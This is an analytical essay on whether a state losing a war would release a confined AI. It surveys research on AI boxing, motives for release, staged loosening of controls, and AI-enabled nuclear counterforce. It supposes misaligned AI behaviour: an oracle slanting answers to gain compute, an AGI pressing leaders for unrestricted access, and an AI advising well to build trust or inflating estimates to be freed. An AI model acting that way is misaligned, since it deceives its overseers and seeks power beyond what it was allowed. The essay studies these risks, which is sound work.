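# Would a group in conflict release a confined AI to win?

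## The scenario and where it was first described

AI confinement, often called "boxing", means running an AI system with limits on what it can reach, do or decide because the people who hold it do not fully trust it. Most writers on the subject ask whether the limits would hold against an AI smarter than its guards. Fewer consider whether the guards would continue to want the limits, which is probably least certain during a war.

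Suppose two states are at war and one has an AI that outperforms its best officers and engineers. Tests left the state's leaders unsure how the AI would behave if it could act freely, so they keep it in a sealed building with no connection to outside networks. Staff type in questions, read the answers and decide what to do with them. By the second winter, the front is giving way and the general staff expects to lose the capital within weeks. The AI's advice is good but reaches the field too slowly to prevent this. An adviser proposes connecting the AI to the military networks and drone factories and letting it run the war. The AI might save the state, but it might also pursue a goal nobody gave it, and once it controls the networks and factories, there may be no way to stop it.

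The system in the sealed building is a *confined AI*, an AI system whose owner deliberately limits what it can reach, do or decide. The *owner* is the group that holds the AI and can release it. Here the owner is a state, but it could also be a company, a military or a faction. A *release* is a human decision to remove some or all of the limits, so loosening them a little every month also counts. An *escape* happens when the AI gets past its limits without its owner's decision, for instance through a flaw in the software that confines it.

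The adviser hopes for victory, and perhaps for a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to impose one's will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. The term is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which the researcher Kaj Sotala quotes as a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination" in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. Sotala means an advantage held by the AI, whereas a wartime owner wants the advantage for itself. This difference matters a great deal if the AI is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its owner didn't intend. The worst outcome for the leaders, short of extinction, is *loss of control*, in which no human group can correct or stop the AI. Releasing an AI is not by definition a loss of control, since its owner might still be able to switch it off.

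### Why anyone would confine an AI

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the existing proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Some proposals would give the AI safe goals. But nobody has managed to write human values down precisely enough for a machine, and an AI with slightly wrong goals could do enormous harm without being hostile. It would tend to seek extra resources and its own continued existence, because both help with almost any goal. Confinement tries to limit the damage from outside, without having to get the AI's goals right.

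Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines AI confinement as restricting an AGI to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorization. There are many ideas for doing this. The owner could ask only questions that a human could in principle have answered unaided, such as which of two possible cancer cures to pursue first. It could wipe the AI's memory after each job. It could also mix in test questions whose answers it already knows, or leave tempting resources in forbidden places and watch whether the AI tries to get them. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that no such scheme can be perfectly leakproof if the owner is able to observe the AI, because observing it lets information out.

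Sotala and Yampolskiy report a rough consensus that external limits may gain time with less advanced AIs but are useless against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They still recommend boxing, somewhat cautiously, as a first line of defence, because a team that built an AGI unexpectedly might have no other safeguards ready. A cheap, ready-made box would be better than none, unless having it led the team to believe they had done enough.

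The best-known design for a confined AI is the *oracle*, a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, credits the name to Bostrom. The design appealed partly because people thought such a machine would need no goals. The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* traces that idea to ordinary experience, where someone who answers "7:30" when asked the time does not seem to be pursuing a goal, even though the reply depends on a complicated brain and an implicit wish to answer. An oracle could also have hidden goals that make it go wrong. The goal of answering accurately would give it a reason to slant its present answers so that people give it more computing power, while the goal of answering as many questions as possible would give it a reason to steer people towards easy ones.

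Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought an oracle could be safe if it were "just a calculator" that computed what people asked and took no goal-directed action of its own, leaving final decisions to humans. He added that the first team to build even this limited kind of oracle could use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from creating an AGI.

### A box that holds and an owner who opens it

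All of this assumes that the owner wants the AI to stay confined. Sotala (2016) argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that this assumption is unsafe. Even if perfect engineering keeps the AI from escaping on its own, confinement fails if the owner ends it, or if a second group builds a similar AI and deliberately frees it. The owner has an ongoing reason to release the AI, because a free AI would serve its makers better than a confined one.

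The fullest early statement of the objection is section 5.1.1 of the 2015 survey, under the heading "Oracles are likely to be released". Sotala and Yampolskiy argue mainly from speed. Trading algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, far too fast for a person to approve each decision, and a firm that insisted on approval would lose to firms that did not. The US military also aimed to shift the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a human must order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a human supervises and can interfere. With some missile defences, the operator already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They conclude that in any broad domain with high stakes, an adversary and a need to act quickly, autonomous systems will probably take over more and more, and an owner whose opponents use them may have little choice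 but to do the same.

War fits that description almost exactly. But the examples are weaker evidence about a confined AI than they seem, because nobody who installs a trading algorithm thinks it might turn on them. In his 2016 post, Sotala mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, as a sign that companies will accept large risks for large profits. But Knight Capital's loss was limited, while the harm from losing control of a very capable AI may be unlimited. The record of automation supports the claim that owners hand over tasks when human approval slows them down, but it is not much evidence of what owners would do if they believed the machine might destroy them.

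Sotala and Yampolskiy take a separate argument about such owners from the economist James Miller's *Singularity Rising* (2012). A person close to death, whether from illness or from being on the losing side of a war, might free even an AGI that they knew to be dangerous. This would be rational if they cared mainly about their own survival and preferred a small chance of it to near-certain death. This is the opening case in brief, and it goes further than the argument from speed because the owner can believe every warning about the AI and still let it out. It is unclear how many real leaders would meet Miller's condition, since losing a war often does not mean death for the people who decide, and a government is made up of many people.

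Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that oracles may be a useful stepping stone towards safe, freely acting AI. They are not a solution by themselves, because an owner can turn one into a free agent with relatively little effort and many people will have an incentive to do so. Confinement can also become meaningless without anyone releasing the AI. If its advice keeps proving right, officials may stop checking it, and following it exactly protects them from blame. The leaders in the sealed-building case could come to rely on their adviser in this way without ever meeting to hear his proposal.

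### Five reasons to let an AI go

In the 2016 post Sotala gave four reasons for voluntary release. By the time of his book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) he had five:

- economic benefit or competitive pressure
- criminal or terrorist purposes, the addition of 2018
- ethical or philosophical conviction
- confidence that the AI is safe
- desperation, including being close to death

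Sotala expects competition to lead startups to take the risk in order to overtake established companies, which would hold back because they could lose a great deal from a malfunction. States that are behind would likewise seem more likely to take the risk than states that are comfortably ahead. The ethical motive covers people who think confining a mind is wrong, and also the designer who comes to see the AI as something like a child, even while knowing that it cannot suffer. An owner may also release an AI out of confidence, thinking either that it is too weak to be a threat or, rightly or wrongly, that it shares human values.

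The word "disjunctive" in Sotala's titles means that any one of the routes would be enough. That answers critics who say that AI catastrophe needs a long chain of unlikely events, but it doesn't show how likely any single route is, and the number of motives listed is not evidence of how often a release would happen. The list also separates motives that a war would tend to combine. The leaders of a losing state are in a competition, may be desperate, and have good reason to want to hear that the AI is safe after all. They will be more receptive to an engineer who tells them so in the last month of the war than in the first. A release that looks desperate from outside may therefore owe a good deal to confidence that the AI is safe.

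Desperation is the least developed of the motives that bear on war. Sotala's summary of the chapter ends with four sample futures, each combining entries from his table of possibilities, and none has a desperate owner. In two of them the AIs escape, in another their owners release them gradually for economic reasons, and in the last an AI stays formally confined while running a company through its advice.

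A closer match comes from fiction. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, has a vignette in which an American AGI presses the country's leaders for unrestricted access to all defence systems, arguing that only an AGI can stop a Chinese one. They give in on 27 May 2030. Within twelve hours the Chinese AGI judges the threat to be nearly certain and responds worldwide, and the two systems wreck each other along with most advanced technology. The American leaders act out of fear of what the Chinese AGI is about to do, even though they are not losing, and the argument for release comes from the AI that stands to gain from it. The story is not evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that a military readership had already met the idea that fear alone, without defeat, could lead a country to release an AI.

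### Where release fits in the classifications of AI risk

Unlike lists of motives, which start from the AI's owner, Yampolskiy (2016), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, starts from the dangerous AI and asks how it became dangerous. He sorts the answers by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. Three of the causes are outside the AI (someone's purpose, someone's mistake and the environment), and the fourth is changes the system makes to itself. He letters the eight resulting categories a to h.

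| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) AI weapons, criminal software, sabotage by an insider | (b) hacking, harmful orders, outsiders freeing an AI from a laboratory |
| By mistake | (c) design errors, goals at odds with human values | (d) undetected bugs, misread commands |
| Environment | (e) a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | (f) a hardware fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit |
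| Independently | (g) a self-improving AI that develops goals of its own | (h) a self-improving AI past the human level, perhaps after years of feigned harmlessness |

Cell b comes closest to covering a wartime release. In it, Yampolskiy describes an unsafe AI that is being tested in a dedicated laboratory and that nobody intended to deploy. Hackers, abolitionists or campaigners for machine rights then help it escape. All of them are outsiders acting against the owner's wishes. The cell does not include an owner who releases the AI himself, although he has access to it and could do so without help.

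The person who releases the AI is hard to place in the table. His act is deliberate, which points to cell b, but the fault that makes it dangerous is most likely a design error from cell c, which did no harm while the AI was confined. Yampolskiy grants that most of the problems he describes could go in more than one cell. The table does not show that great harm may require both a misaligned AI and its release. Yampolskiy's main worry about the "on purpose" row is people who build or corrupt an AI out of malice, and he holds that little could stop them once AIs are widespread. The leaders in the opening case bear no malice towards their own side and would rather not take the risk, so his pessimism does not automatically apply to them.

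*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a later and larger scheme by Turchin and Denkenberger, has a similar gap. It sorts risks in a table, with rows for the AI's level of power and columns for the kind of agent at fault. One column is for humans who "rationally" accept a risk of catastrophe for gain, with owners of large AI companies as the likely example. One row is for "Jailed AI", a system that has already turned against its creators but remains under their control. A wartime release belongs in the cell where this row and column meet, which is empty. The row's only entry is an AI that causes a catastrophe to escape.

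### The dispute over whether researchers had overlooked it

Sotala came to think that research on AI confinement had neglected the possibility that people would release an AI voluntarily. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *Focus on technical solutions to x-risk rather than political or societal*, he named the main papers on confinement: Chalmers (2010), Yampolskiy (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2016). As far as he could find, they all discussed only whether containment was feasible, so a reader would come away thinking that successful containment was enough. In his experience, informal debates neglected voluntary release too. Someone would suggest boxing, someone else would answer that you cannot box an AI smarter than you, and the conversation would turn to whether intelligence is magic. The only detailed treatment of voluntary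 release that he could recall was in his own papers.

Another participant replied that the researchers already knew this. The participant claimed that everyone who had done useful work on oracles assumed the world would end if several organisations each had one for a significant time. These researchers were asking the narrower question of whether someone who had the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world. On this view, confinement was a way for a single careful holder to gain a decisive advantage quickly and use it to reach a good future. Nobody was relying on many owners to keep their oracles confined for decades.

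The reply is hard to check, as its author admitted, because it concerns beliefs that people did not publish. No journal of the 2010s would have printed such a plan, and the evidence would be in blogs and private letters. Sotala found the claim plausible and said it left him more frustrated, since the public was still hearing the weaker argument. The other participant thought people had kept quiet because the plan, if stated openly, would sound like a small group asking to run the universe.

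Judging by the published record, Sotala seems to have the stronger case. The passage he quoted from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom is pessimistic about most control methods and bases its hopes on improving them, but it doesn't discuss why an owner might give them up. The reply also has some support, because Karnofsky's suggestion that the first team could use its oracle to forestall all others was public, and Sotala and Yampolskiy had reported it themselves.

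But the reply offers little reassurance about a war. It assumes a single holder with a lead and several months to use it well. The state in the opening case has only weeks, and the timetable is set by its enemy, which may have its own AI.

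## Deciding what counts as a release

The leaders of the losing state could give the AI more freedom without giving it full control of the war. For example, they could feed it live radar data but keep it away from the drone factories, or let it run air defence for a single night. In most releases, the owner would probably lift one limit and keep the others. An estimate of how likely a release is therefore means little unless we specify which limit is lifted. Armies already let software fire at incoming missiles with only seconds for a human to object, but there is no known case of an army letting an AI it distrusted copy itself wherever it liked.

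### Six steps from advice to self-copying

The most cautious way for a state to get some use out of the AI is to ask it for advice and have people check the advice before anyone acts on it. The state gets better plans than its own officers would write, and it can stop asking at any time. But it gives up some secrecy, because it has to tell the AI about the war to get useful advice, and a checker may miss a flaw.

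Following the AI's advice unchecked saves the checkers' time, but the owner loses its last chance to catch a harmful plan before carrying it out. The general staff can formally reverse this decision just as easily, by ordering the checks to resume, but by then the officers who did them may be at the front or may no longer understand the plans well enough to find faults.

With access to tools and networks, the AI can search databases, run programs, read sensors and send messages itself. It can use current information and carry out tasks instead of telling a person how to do them. The owner gives up isolation, which was the main obstacle to an escape. Staff can disconnect the AI, but they cannot recall what it sent while it was connected, and they may not know what that was.

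When an AI has authority to act without approval, it can act faster, but its owner can no longer reject its actions in advance. A person may still watch and step in, which is the "on the loop" arrangement that the US military was already aiming for. The owner can withdraw the authority within a minute if somebody notices a problem, but that won't stop a missile already in the air.

Once the AI controls weapons, power stations or factories, its owner can coordinate forces faster than any human staff could, but has also handed over some of the means of forcing the AI to stop. Taking back control gets harder with time, even if the AI behaves well, because the army reorganises around it. Crews leave, manual controls fall out of use, and the enemy would face no opposition while the system was switched off.

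Letting the AI copy or modify itself is the hardest step to reverse. Copies at several sites would survive the bombing of one, and an AI that improved its own code might become more useful every week. But once the AI had changed itself, the owner's earlier tests would no longer apply to it. To reverse the decision, the owner would also have to find every copy, because anyone who has the *model weights*, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI, can start it again.

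Owners don't have to take these steps in this order. A missile battery can have authority to fire without an internet connection, and a laboratory could let an AI rewrite itself inside a sealed building. How far an owner can undo a step also depends on the AI. A weak system with network access may do little harm before someone disconnects it, but that access alone might be enough for a misaligned superintelligence to do harm the owner can't undo.

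It also matters who can undo a step. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, President Trump defined "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. He also required that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's approval. This rule is clearly meant to stop a supplier from switching off a weapon during a battle. But it also removes an off switch outside the chain of command, so a government that regretted a release would have to reverse it itself.

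### What confinement costs in a war

Confining an AI disadvantages its owner most when events move fast, mainly because human approval takes time. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 defensive actions an hour, such as moving a radar, jamming a signal or shooting down a drone, and the officers on duty can properly check 60, or one a minute. The commander must either let the other 940 go ahead unchecked or let them lapse. If they lapse, the state loses 94% of the actions, though somewhat less of their value if the officers pick the important ones to check. Checking all 1,000 in the hour would take almost 17 times as many officers, or the same officers spending 3.6 seconds on each action.

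The commander could also release the AI partially, by approving all routine actions in advance. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 actions are routine, like shooting down unmanned drones over the state's own territory. The officers then check 60 of the remaining 100, and only 40 actions, 4% of the total, lapse. This recovers nearly all of the lost speed, but it depends on how the actions are sorted. If the AI decides which ones are routine, the officers see only what it sends them. They could instead let everything through and check 60 actions at random afterwards, but they would have only a 6% chance of finding a single harmful action among the 1,000. If there were ten, the chance of finding at least one would be about 46%.

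Real armies face a version of this problem. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Isolation has a different drawback. An AI in a sealed building has only the information staff have typed in, and in a war of drones and missiles an hour-old picture of the front may be useless. A one-way data link would help, since it lets sensor readings in and nothing out, but staff would still have to carry the AI's answers out of the building.

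Tests delay the AI's use, and each improved version needs new ones. Military leaders are already impatient with such delays for simpler equipment. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone systems (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Under the order, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and officials are to issue interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. That is sensible for a drone jammer, which can fail only in limited ways. The comparison is harder to make fairly with a distrusted AI, because the harm from delay appears in casualty reports every day, while the harm from the AI may not appear until it is too late to correct. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts pressure to deploy before adequate safety testing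 among the factors that make every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

### Confined in name only

An owner can accept all these drawbacks and still lose control of its own decisions. In his summary of the 2018 chapter, Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Such an AI can decide what the company does without network access or formal authority. In his Google version, the AI's advice leads the firm into more and more questionable acts, and code it has written, which people can't easily follow, sabotages other organisations' AI projects.

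Sotala wrote in 2016 that the people who are supposed to check the advice might lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to do it. Hiring more officers would help with time but not with confidence. He also cites Wallach and Allen's example of military robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. If a soldier trusts the robot and fires where it points, the robot is more or less choosing the targets, so arming it would change little.

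The case does not fit a war perfectly. Good plans often fail in war for reasons nobody could have foreseen, so a losing state's AI is very unlikely to have an unbroken record. But it may not need one, because if it has been right more often than the generals, officers will still find it safer to follow it than to overrule it.

A long run of good advice is also weaker evidence than it seems. When staff always follow the AI, they never find out what the alternatives would have achieved, and a misaligned AI would have good reason to advise well while building trust. The owner could instead test the officers who check the advice, by slipping in deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many they reject. If the officers pass nearly all of them, the checks provide little protection.

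If release is defined as a human decision, a general who orders his staff to stop reviewing the AI's plans has partly released it, but a staff that gradually stops reviewing them has not. The danger is much the same in both cases, so an estimate of the total danger has to add gradual lapses separately.

### What armed forces do and what they rule out

The United States is the easiest country to follow because so many of its military documents reach the press, but it is a poor guide to what China or Russia allows. By late 2026 its forces routinely used AI for advice. Siegel writes in *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI "Data Minutes" for Multi-Domain Missions* that commanders' updates at US Army Pacific open with a "data minute" on uses of generative AI and AI agents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the number of AI users grew by about 1.42 million over a year,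 though much of that use is presumably office work.

The Pentagon has also started to connect these systems. In June 2026 it announced a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's reporters had also seen a new version of the US targeting doctrine, which the military approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes a current practice in which a human initiates actions and a future one with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

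A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, whose relevant chapter is about the future. The official denied that US forces had already given AI authority over strikes, but did not promise that they never would. Missile defences come closest to an exception, but Sotala describes them as automatic rather than autonomous, because they run preprogrammed sequences in a structured setting.

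US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also leaves a good deal of room for interpretation. Reviewers must check that a weapon's design lets the people using it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a much weaker standard than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

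The closest thing to a refusal came in November 2026, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the two countries' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear launch. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Much also depends on the word "major", because a losing state that wanted an AI to run its air defence for a night would have good reason to classify that as a minor action.

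The United States is preparing to use far more autonomous equipment. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine the military's drone programmes, to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Army guidance calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and similar weapons, by the 2028 fiscal year (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Neither target specifies how much the software will be able to do without approval.

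The Pentagon is stricter about code. Since 8 September 2026, its developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Pentagon probably did not have self-modifying AI in mind, but an AI that rewrote its own safety functions without being asked would clearly break the rule.

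Whether people follow such rules is less certain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed one official on each of 10 Pentagon AI projects, out of more than 300. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the answers about monitoring matter because monitoring is most of the control people have left once an AI can act without approval.

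None of these sources describes a confined AI in the full sense. The officers who use these systems worry about mistakes, but there is little sign that they expect the software to act against them. The American record is therefore better evidence about how people gradually loosen controls than about what a desperate owner would do with an AI it feared.

### Telling a crisis release from slow loosening

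Slow loosening happens mostly through rule changes, often outside any emergency. The US Department of Homeland Security, which is not an armed force, quietly revised its AI policy so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including bans on particular uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* adds that the officer must consult other officials, record the reasons and stay within the law. The revision made later exceptions much easier to grant, though it did not release anything itself. AI developers have also revised their own safety policies, and those changes should be read the same way.

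A crisis release should look different to anyone inside the government. The order would come from the head of government or the high command, within days of a defeat or an alarming report about the enemy. It would lift several limits at once and cancel scheduled tests. Engineers would start connecting the AI's building to the military networks, and some of those responsible for safety would object, resign or lose their posts. A rival might see only the results, such as drones that suddenly respond faster than a human staff could direct them.

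Most signs of slow loosening are numbers that change gradually, such as the number of actions per checker or the share of the AI's recommendations that staff reject. Another sign is unfilled oversight jobs. KJZZ reported that the Pentagon group that helps teach the responsible-AI guidelines was authorized to hire 10 people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

The timing of a change can mislead about whether a conflict caused it. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the April targeting doctrine came out of a process lasting several years, and NDTV's report leaves open whether it was a product of the war with Iran. An expiry date is probably a better clue, because a leader who lifts a limit for an emergency can promise to restore it afterwards, while a revised doctrine stays in force until someone revises it again.

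Loosening an AI's confinement slowly can also make a release during a crisis smaller and harder to notice. If the state in the opening case had connected its AI to the military networks a year earlier, and had let it run air defence since the autumn, the adviser's proposal in the second winter would only extend an existing permission. A commander might grant it quickly, without asking the government.

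## Estimating whether a release would win the conflict

An owner has little reason to release an AI that would not change how the conflict ends, so it makes sense to estimate the benefit of release before asking how the owner would weigh the risks. The benefit is only what a free AI could achieve beyond what it already does by giving advice. A confined AI can design weapons, plan campaigns and search sonar recordings for submarines. Releasing it would also let it do tasks that are too fast for human go-betweens, such as steering thousands of drones at once or moving through an enemy's computer network.

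How much of an advantage the AI must provide depends on what its owner needs. The leaders in the opening case want to save their capital, which takes far less than a decisive advantage over every rival. Most writers on the subject discuss decisive advantage, and much of their disagreement is about whether any AI could defeat a state with nuclear weapons.

### Two conditions for a decisive advantage

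*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. That argument assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. According to the paper, this would require the AI to improve military capability extremely rapidly or discontinuously. The AI would also have to be able to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

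The leap matters because an advantage is relative to rivals. If AI improved a state's forces gradually, rivals could keep rough parity by running their own projects, and they would have time to see what was coming and interfere.

Katzke and Futerman discuss developing AI, and releasing one works somewhat differently. A confined AI can improve slowly for years and then reach the battlefield in a single night. Its gradual progress could therefore look like a sudden leap to the enemy, unless the enemy has a similar AI or the owner has been loosening the AI's limits all along.

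They assume both conditions only for the sake of argument, to show that racing would be dangerous even if both held. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. They add that a decisive advantage requires very rapid growth, which is also when, in theory, the risk of losing control is highest. An owner who expects the AI to win outright therefore has to expect it to be just as formidable if it turns out to be misaligned.

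### The case that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides have this capability. A "splendid first strike" could remove it by destroying the rival's whole arsenal at once, but the attacker would have to know where every weapon was, including those on submarines and mobile launchers.

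The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest of today's submarines. He also thinks millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, and superhuman hacking could shut down much of an opposing military.

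Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, where the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which weakens the comparison. His example for missile defence has a similar weakness. Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 Iranian missiles, but if they had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% could have destroyed three cities.

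An attacker may not need to destroy every enemy nuclear weapon. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale writes that it would have to destroy almost all silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, so that too few weapons survive to deter it. He thinks AI-assisted research could make such a strike practical. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he writes that if the strike worked, a great-power war might begin and end within hours.

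Submarines are the hardest part of the problem. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes how AI might eventually expose them. Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic trace of a hull from background noise. AI may also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive detectors easier to use at sea, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, the following decade would bring a century of progress, which is much faster change than navies plan their submarines for.

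*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the general view the "dominance doctrine" and breaks it into steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. The leader then uses this advantage to develop new weapons, and uses the weapons to disarm everyone else easily. The paper quotes Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors as supporters of the doctrine. They compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The doctrine also depends, according to the paper, on the belief that the operators can keep the AI under control. The owner of a confined AI has doubts about this, so even if the doctrine is right about weapons, it doesn't follow that the owner would be the one to win.

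### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon gives the most detailed answer in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He objects to crediting AI with any power that physics allows, because people could then imagine limitless threats and would have no way to plan against them. He instead asks what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. For example, it could not know a general's route of attack in advance if the general chose it in private by tossing a coin.

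Fearon then argues that a nuclear state has an answer to each of the proposed routes.

| Route to disarming a nuclear rival | What the rival could do |
|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile launchers | Add decoys, keep bombers airborne, hide weapons on the seabed or move submarines into large lakes |
| Missile defence | Send more missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs in and place them beforehand |
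| Disabling command by cyberattack | Cut nuclear systems off from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes |

Russia has already started on such countermeasures. Its worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon adds that the effect of a cyberattack on command systems would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government.

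He also argues more generally from complexity, since a disarming strike involves thousands of steps that all have to work, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. Suppose the enemy has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one, independently. The chance of sinking all ten is only about 60%. At 99% each, it rises to about 90%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a new sensor might find every submarine or have a flaw that made it miss them all. This makes the odds harder to know, and the attacker would find out only during the attack whether the sensor worked.

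*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that shows why these odds matter so much. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of making the attempt. The attacker breaks even when the value of winning, V, satisfies πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the smallest prize worth striking for is

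V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth about 68 when π is 60%, but only about 12 when π is 90%. An AI could therefore make a strike much more tempting without making it certain to succeed. The leaders would have trouble checking π themselves and might have to ask the confined AI, which would have good reason to give a high estimate if it wanted to be free.

For a race to AGI, the same paper instead assumes that the first side to obtain an AGI aligned with its own aims would dominate the other completely, so it would have no second strike to fear. Fearon denies this assumption. If he is right, the nuclear formula still applies after one side has the AGI.

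The best objection to Fearon is that states might adapt their arsenals too slowly. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against an unchanged arsenal, and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that the response could be very slow. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take ten years. It is also unclear whether any modification would protect existing systems against weaknesses that an AI discovered.

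Some quick countermeasures are themselves dangerous. Missiles that need no contact after launch would be safe from hackers, but nobody could call them back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who run the nuclear forces, although he considers such powers fanciful.

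In a war that will be over in weeks, neither side has time to build many new weapons. The enemy can't build new submarines, and the owner can't build millions of drones or interceptors, even if its AI has designed them. Existing arsenals also include weapons that are hard to find. So Fearon seems to be right about a sudden disarming strike by a desperate owner. The most likely exception is a cyberattack, because it needs no factories. His argument is weaker if the owner has been preparing in secret for several years.

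### What a release could win without disarming anyone

Fearon uses North Korea to illustrate how much nuclear weapons protect a state. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States still can't safely invade it, despite having thousands more warheads. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may win.

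In the opening case, if the losing state has nuclear weapons, it can already threaten an army approaching its capital and needs the AI less. If only its enemy has them, a release that was too successful could frighten the enemy into using them. A state probably has the most to gain from a release in a war where neither side can threaten nuclear retaliation.

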